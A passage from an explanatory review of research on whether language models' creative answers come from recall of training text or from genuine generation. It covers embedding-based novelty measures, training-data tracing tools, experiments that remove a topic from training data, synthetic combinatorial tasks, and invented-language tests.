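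The writers judged whether an expression seemed original to them, as AUT judges do. They didn't check whether the idea behind it was in the training text. The study is good evidence against using n-gram novelty as a creativity score, but it can't show how often a model's new wording expresses an old idea.

### Searching by meaning

Embeddings offer a way to look for the same content in other words. AUT researchers use them to measure how far a use is from the object. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, use them to measure how far a model's output $y$ is from the most similar passage $d$ in its training text $C$:

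$$\text{novelty}(y) = \min_{d \in C}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(y),\phi(d))\bigr)$$

Here $\phi$ is the program that turns a text into an embedding. A use very distant from "brick" would score low on this measure if some page had already described it.

Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose training text is public. For each output, a fast program picked the 100 most similar passages from the training text, and a slower, more precise one compared them with pieces of the output 50 to 500 tokens long. The researchers then divided each similarity score by the typical score for human writing that was not in the training text. A result of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training text as that human writing is, and a higher result means it is closer.

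When continuing a document written by a person, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Without a document to continue, both wrote text closer to their training text. By this measure, a model with a good prompt is not much more derivative than a human writer, at least for small models and long passages.

The researchers also looked at correct answers to questions, so that nonsense wouldn't count as novelty. Post-trained models generally gave answers further from the training text than base models did, which agrees with Padmakumar's result rather than Lu's. However, Davydov and colleagues searched only the pretraining text, so an answer that a model might have learned almost word for word during post-training would still count as new.

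An answer may also be further from the training text partly because it is less accurate. In one of the researchers' examples, the models were asked what happens if you swallow gum. The base version of SmolLM2 answered that it "is not harmful" and got a similarity score of 4.88. The post-trained version answered that gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51, so it looked much more novel. The researchers count both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through your system, which makes the second answer less accurate.

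Larger SmolLM2 models stayed closer to their training text than smaller ones did, which the researchers think may reflect more memorisation. If this trend continued at larger sizes, large chatbots would recall more than these experiments suggest. But the largest model they tested had 1.7 billion parameters, and the trend was less clear for the original SmolLM.

A search by meaning would catch "hold books upright with a brick" more reliably than a search for exact words. But embeddings also reflect topic and style, so the search might match a page about building shelves from bricks that never mentions bookends. Someone would still have to read the closest passages to see whether they contain the idea.

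### Looking up a creative phrase

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets anyone using an OLMo chatbot check an answer against the model's training text, including the text from post-training. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in that text. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer, and shows up to ten documents containing each. This takes four and a half seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens.

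In one demonstration, OLMo wrote a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien. One line in the story, "I'm going on an adventure", matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues use this example to show that expressions that look creative may not be new. A reader who didn't know the line might well have credited OLMo with it.

The example proves that the phrase was in the model's training text, but a model could also produce a short, natural sentence like this by combining common words. Liu and colleagues say that users shouldn't treat the matching documents as the cause of what a model wrote. They don't report how often creative-looking phrases have a match. Because the tool highlights only the parts that match, a few striking examples could make a model look more derivative than it is.

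Like n-gram novelty, OLMoTrace can miss an idea that the training text expresses in different words. If OLMo suggested holding books upright with a brick, the tool might highlight nothing, even if the training text contained a hundred pages about brick bookends.

### Tracing answers to the AUT

A search found no study that traced models' AUT answers back to their training text, but researchers have done something similar for other tests. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a 2026 study of invented-language puzzles, searched eight large bodies of text for its questions and answers and found no direct overlap. It also found that the correct answers to two of the puzzles couldn't be predicted from which words usually follow each other.

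Finding no match is stronger evidence against memorisation for those puzzles than it would be for the AUT. An answer in an invented language has to take a particular form, so a model could have memorised it only from text close to that form. On the AUT, a use for a brick can be worded in hundreds of ways, so a search could miss it even if it were in the training text.

To trace AUT answers, researchers could ask an OLMo model for uses for a brick and reduce each answer to its core idea, such as "bookend". They could then retrieve every passage in which "brick" occurs near "bookend", "books" or "shelf", and have people check whether each passage suggests that use. Counting words that occur near each other wouldn't be enough, because "brick" and "books" can share a paragraph about building a library. On the RAT, however, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues think that such patterns explain models'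 wrong answers.

The researchers would also need to search the training text for human answers. There is a good chance that a use a student came up with during the test already appears somewhere in trillions of words. The uses that people label as new would make a useful baseline. If 80% of those were in OLMo's training text, finding 80% of OLMo's own answers there would be weak evidence of recall. It would be much stronger evidence if only 30% of people's new uses were there.

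Finding a model's answer in its training text shows only that the model could have learned the idea there, not that it needed that text to come up with it. Testing whether it did requires removing the text and training the model again, as *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) did.

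## Training a model without the topic it is asked about

If a model was trained on no text about cleaning teeth, it can't be recalling such text when it suggests ways to clean them. Removing a topic from the training text is therefore a stronger control than searching that text for the model's ideas, provided the removal is complete. The model could still fill in a template it learned from text about other things.

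### Models that hadn't read about toothbrushes

In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak, Lehman and Stanley tested whether ignorance of a topic makes a model more creative. They trained a small model of about one billion parameters from scratch on roughly 21.6 billion tokens of web text. For one version they filtered out text about dental hygiene, and for another, text about neuroevolution, which designs neural networks by a process modelled on natural selection. The filter matched a list of words and phrases and their translations. The dental list has 31 entries, including "toothbrush", "fluoride", "dentist" and "listerine".

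Training a larger model from scratch for each topic would have cost too much, so the researchers tried to make an existing one forget the topic instead. They started with the seven-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens of unfiltered text, and post-trained it on conversations with the topic filtered out. They relied on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge as they learn new material. They covered the same two topics plus vaccination and backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's weights.

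Each model answered three requests per topic, 32 times each. One was "Can you help me invent something to clean between my teeth?" For comparison, the researchers gave the same requests to a model of the same size that had no topic filtered out, first directly and then with an instruction to pretend it didn't know the topic. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated every idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, usefulness and feasibility.

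The ordinary small model mostly suggested existing products or additions to them, such as a floss holder or a toothbrush with Bluetooth. When told to pretend ignorance, it sometimes recommended floss anyway. The model trained without dental text suggested a mouth-cleaning drone and a "tongue stone", which the user pushes around with their tongue to clean their teeth.

| Model | Topic | Novelty, against both comparisons | Other ratings |
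|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, trained without the topic | Dental hygiene | Higher (p < .001) | Less feasible (p < .001) |
| 1 billion, trained without the topic | Neuroevolution | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 7 billion, made to forget | Dental hygiene | Higher (p < .001) | More useful (p < .01) |
| 7 billion, made to forget | Vaccination | Higher (p < .001) | Usefulness mostly similar |
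| 7 billion, made to forget | Neuroevolution | Higher (p < .001) | Usefulness mostly similar |
| 7 billion, made to forget | Backpropagation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The researchers show average scores only in charts and give significance levels in the text. A low p-value means that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the gap's size. They trained only one filtered model per topic and size, so some of the differences could come from random variation between training runs.

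A stronger commercial model then developed each idea into a practical proposal. For example, it gave the tongue stone a porous coating containing a synthetic form of the mineral in tooth enamel. After this step, the small model's dental ideas were as feasible as the others and remained more novel. But the stronger model's training data included plenty about dentistry, so only the small model's ideas from before this step are evidence about recall.

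### New ideas or familiar patterns

The small model, trained without most of the dental text, could still suggest ways to clean teeth. We would expect this if models can build answers from other knowledge. However, its ideas were less feasible than the ordinary model's.

Some of the ideas look like filled-in templates. The paper prints three of the small model's dental ideas, and each describes something for the reader to imagine, then names it with the phrase "which we can call". One of them, "Dash", cleans teeth while monitoring the user's health and making personalised recommendations. Nearly the same device could wash hair or massage feet. Another, "TongueCycle", is harder to adapt to other uses because the tongue drives its tiny projections like a conveyor belt as the user chews and speaks.

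The judge's instructions may have favoured templates. They reserve a score of 8 for a conceptual leap, and one of their examples of such a leap is an autonomous system that navigates. A mouth-cleaning drone fits that description, even though people have suggested drones for many other jobs.

The researchers were looking for ideas new to the world, so the instructions also cap the novelty score of any idea that matches a well-known technique. This applies even if the technique was absent from the model's training text, when the idea would be the best evidence of generation rather than recall. If the small model had been trained on text about brooms but not toothbrushes, and had suggested putting bristles on a stick to scrub teeth, it would have reinvented the toothbrush and scored at most 3 for novelty.

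The ordinary model, which had the same size and design, tended to name existing products when asked to invent something. This suggests that a model trained on the stock answers will often give them. The effect may be weaker on the AUT because its instructions call for unusual answers, while these requests were only for help with an invention.

### How much the models still knew

A word list misses some text about the topic. The sentence "She brushed her teeth before bed" contains none of the 31 dental entries, so the small model could have learned that people clean their teeth with a brush. The list also removes unrelated text, because "Crest" is a brand of toothpaste but also the top of a mountain or a wave. The neuroevolution list includes "speciation", which would remove many pages about biology. The filtered models therefore differed from the ordinary ones in more than the intended topic.

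If a model is already good at language, even a few pages about toothbrushes left in its training text by mistake might teach it a lot about them. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers withheld most or all of the text on certain subjects, including capital cities and the programming language Rust, and later put it back. Models with seven billion parameters then caught up using a fraction of the text they would have needed at the start of training.

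The larger model had clearly retained some information about dental care, since one of its ideas was a "stringless floss" that removes plaque. D'Ambrosio's team acknowledge that these models still mention common items from their topics. Their ideas may therefore be recall of less common text, which the models produce when the usual answers become less likely.

Researchers can test for leaks by asking the model about the removed topic. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on old text, so everything after 1913 is a removed topic. The researchers wrote questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about a later event suggests that newer text slipped in, but a wrong answer is weak evidence that none did, just as a model's failure to recite a test is weak evidence that it never saw the test. The dental study left out questions such as "What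 is a toothbrush?" because the answers would have given the stronger model nothing to develop, but those questions would have been a useful check on how little the small model knew.

Researchers can also disguise the question so that the model can't recognise it, which costs less than retraining. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this on disputes in science, such as whether distant supernovae look faint because of dark energy or because of dust. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted the old theory. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with replacements, about the same as guessing. Even with the names replaced, it got relativity right every time, probably because the formula is recognisable under any names.

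This is weaker evidence of recall than it looks. Two of the five cases were controls that the researchers had made up, so the model can't have read their history, yet accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25%. Changing the names probably removed useful meaning as well as clues to the source. Removing training text avoids this problem because the question stays the same.

### An idea that didn't come back

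Removing a topic from the training text can also make good answers disappear. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model could work out the number zero. They trained a model the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on web text without digits or mathematical symbols, apart from common dates and times. They first turned most numbers into words to keep more pages, and about 45% of the documents remained.

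To check the filter, the researchers also trained a second model on the same amount of unfiltered text and compared how well the two models predicted arithmetic problems. The model trained on filtered text did far worse, which confirms that it had seen little written arithmetic.

The researchers then trained the filtered model on 10,000 sums with the digits 1 to 9, such as 4 − 6 − 1 − 4 = −7. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The model failed on problems such as 3 − 3 = 0, and so did models that had learned no language. Leaving out other digits in a similar way did not cause this failure, so zero seems to be a special case. The models improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those that had learned language first needed about half as many examples as those that had not.

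Zeng and colleagues removed the symbols more thoroughly than the concept, since turning numbers into words probably left "zero" in the text. The model failed even with that help. But it was tiny by current standards, and a sum has one right answer, unlike a request for ways to clean teeth, which has many.

### Counting every answer that wasn't in the training data

With ordinary text, nobody can list every valid answer and check which ones a model has seen. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore invented small tasks in which they could check every answer exactly. One task, Sibling Discovery, is based on wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke connects "shoes" and "spies" through a third word, "sneakers", that is related to both.

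In the task, meaningless symbols replace the words. There are five "parents", each with 500 "children", and a valid answer names two children and then the parent they share. The model never sees a list of who belongs to whom and has to work it out from 50,000 examples. If the order of the two children doesn't matter, the number of valid answers is:

$$5 \times \frac{500 \times 499}{2} = 623{,}750$$

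The examples cover at most 8% of them, so a model that has learned the family structure has plenty of new answers to give. The score is the share of its answers that are valid, absent from the training data and not repeats of each other:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of different valid answers not in the training data}}{\text{number of answers generated}}$$

In the paper's worked example, a model gives eight answers. Three are invalid, two copy training examples and one repeats an earlier answer. The remaining two count, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. In the full task, a model that had learned the rule perfectly and chose at random would score about 0.92, because roughly 8% of its answers would match training examples by chance.

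The researchers wanted to know whether the usual way of training language models encourages copying. Models normally learn to predict each token from the ones before it. In Sibling Discovery, the parent comes after its two children, so the model can easily predict the parent from them. But to write a new answer, the model should choose the parent first and then two of its children. Ordinary training does little to teach this. Instead, the model learns which children follow which other children, and there are hundreds of thousands of such pairs, compared with only 2,500 links between parents and children.

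The researchers therefore added a second kind of training, in which the model has to predict all the tokens at once without seeing the earlier ones. This raised the score of Gemma, a model with two billion parameters, nearly fivefold on Sibling Discovery and a similar task. Much smaller models gained little or nothing, perhaps because this training is too hard for them. In almost all settings, models scored low mainly because they copied training examples, not because they gave invalid or repeated answers.

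Because the researchers knew exactly what was in the models' training data, they could also measure variety separately from originality. As they trained a small model in the ordinary way, its valid answers became steadily more varied. Its score for new answers rose at first and then fell, because more of the varied answers were copied from the training data.

When Gemma had to start each answer from the same blank prompt, it scored close to zero even at higher temperatures, although many of its answers were valid. The researchers think it kept repeating a single new answer rather than copying. Putting a random string of letters before each training example, and a new one before each answer, gave much more varied results.

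These experiments show that a model can produce valid combinations that were not in its training data, although the same model may copy much of the time. The new combinations are modest because each joins two known links in a form that appeared thousands of times in training, so only the content is new. Nagarajan and colleagues say their tasks capture only a small part of creativity, and they did not test models that reason before answering. Such a model might choose the parent in its reasoning and then write the children, which could avoid the difficulty.

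### Following the rules of invented languages

Another way to keep answers out of the training text is to require them in an invented language. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, published in September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues described made-up languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They tested Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode. They gave the models no examples of correct answers and ran each task 50 times per model.

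In one set of tasks, the researchers used pairs of letters that are very rare in English. They asked for an ordinary English story, then for an ordinary story with the rare pairs listed in the prompt, and finally for a story in a language built from those pairs. The table shows the share of letter pairs in a typical story that are rare, after the researchers removed text that wasn't part of the story.

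| Task | GPT-4o | OLMo 2 | Qwen3, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary story, rare pairs listed in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Story in the new language | 56.6% | 70.7% | 62.9% |

The models therefore weren't just repeating unusual letters from the prompt. Llama, the only base model, used hardly any rare pairs even when asked to.

Translation was harder. One task had about 15 rules, including verb endings whose meaning differed between two systems. For example, "-qw" marked the past in one and the future in the other, so copying it gave the wrong tense. All five model versions came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. In a second task, the answer was mostly digits and punctuation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo and Llama.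 Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally got a translation exactly right.

The researchers searched large bodies of text for their rules and answers. They also searched Google for some of the rules and found nothing relevant. Finally, they ran sample answers through 13 tokenizers, programs that split text into tokens and keep common strings as single tokens. The answers least like English split into unusually many tokens, which suggests that such text is rare in training data.

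The tested models could still have seen the rules in training. Only OLMo's training text is public, and OLMo failed the hardest task, so researchers can't look for the rules in the training text of any model that passed it. During early trials, ChatGPT appeared to remember part of a rule weeks after the researchers had tried it. They think it very unlikely that their rules reached the tested models through such trials, but they can't exclude it.

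The exact translations are hard to explain as recall, but the prompt supplied all the new rules, and the models only had to apply them. Someone who lists uses for a brick has to find the new connection without being told what it is.

Mathematics provides better evidence that models can find something no text contained. *The Value of Not Knowing* cites AI's 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Discoveries are by definition absent from the training data, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out, so no model could have solved that problem by recalling the answer. On the AUT, by contrast, a remembered use for a brick can score as well as a new one.
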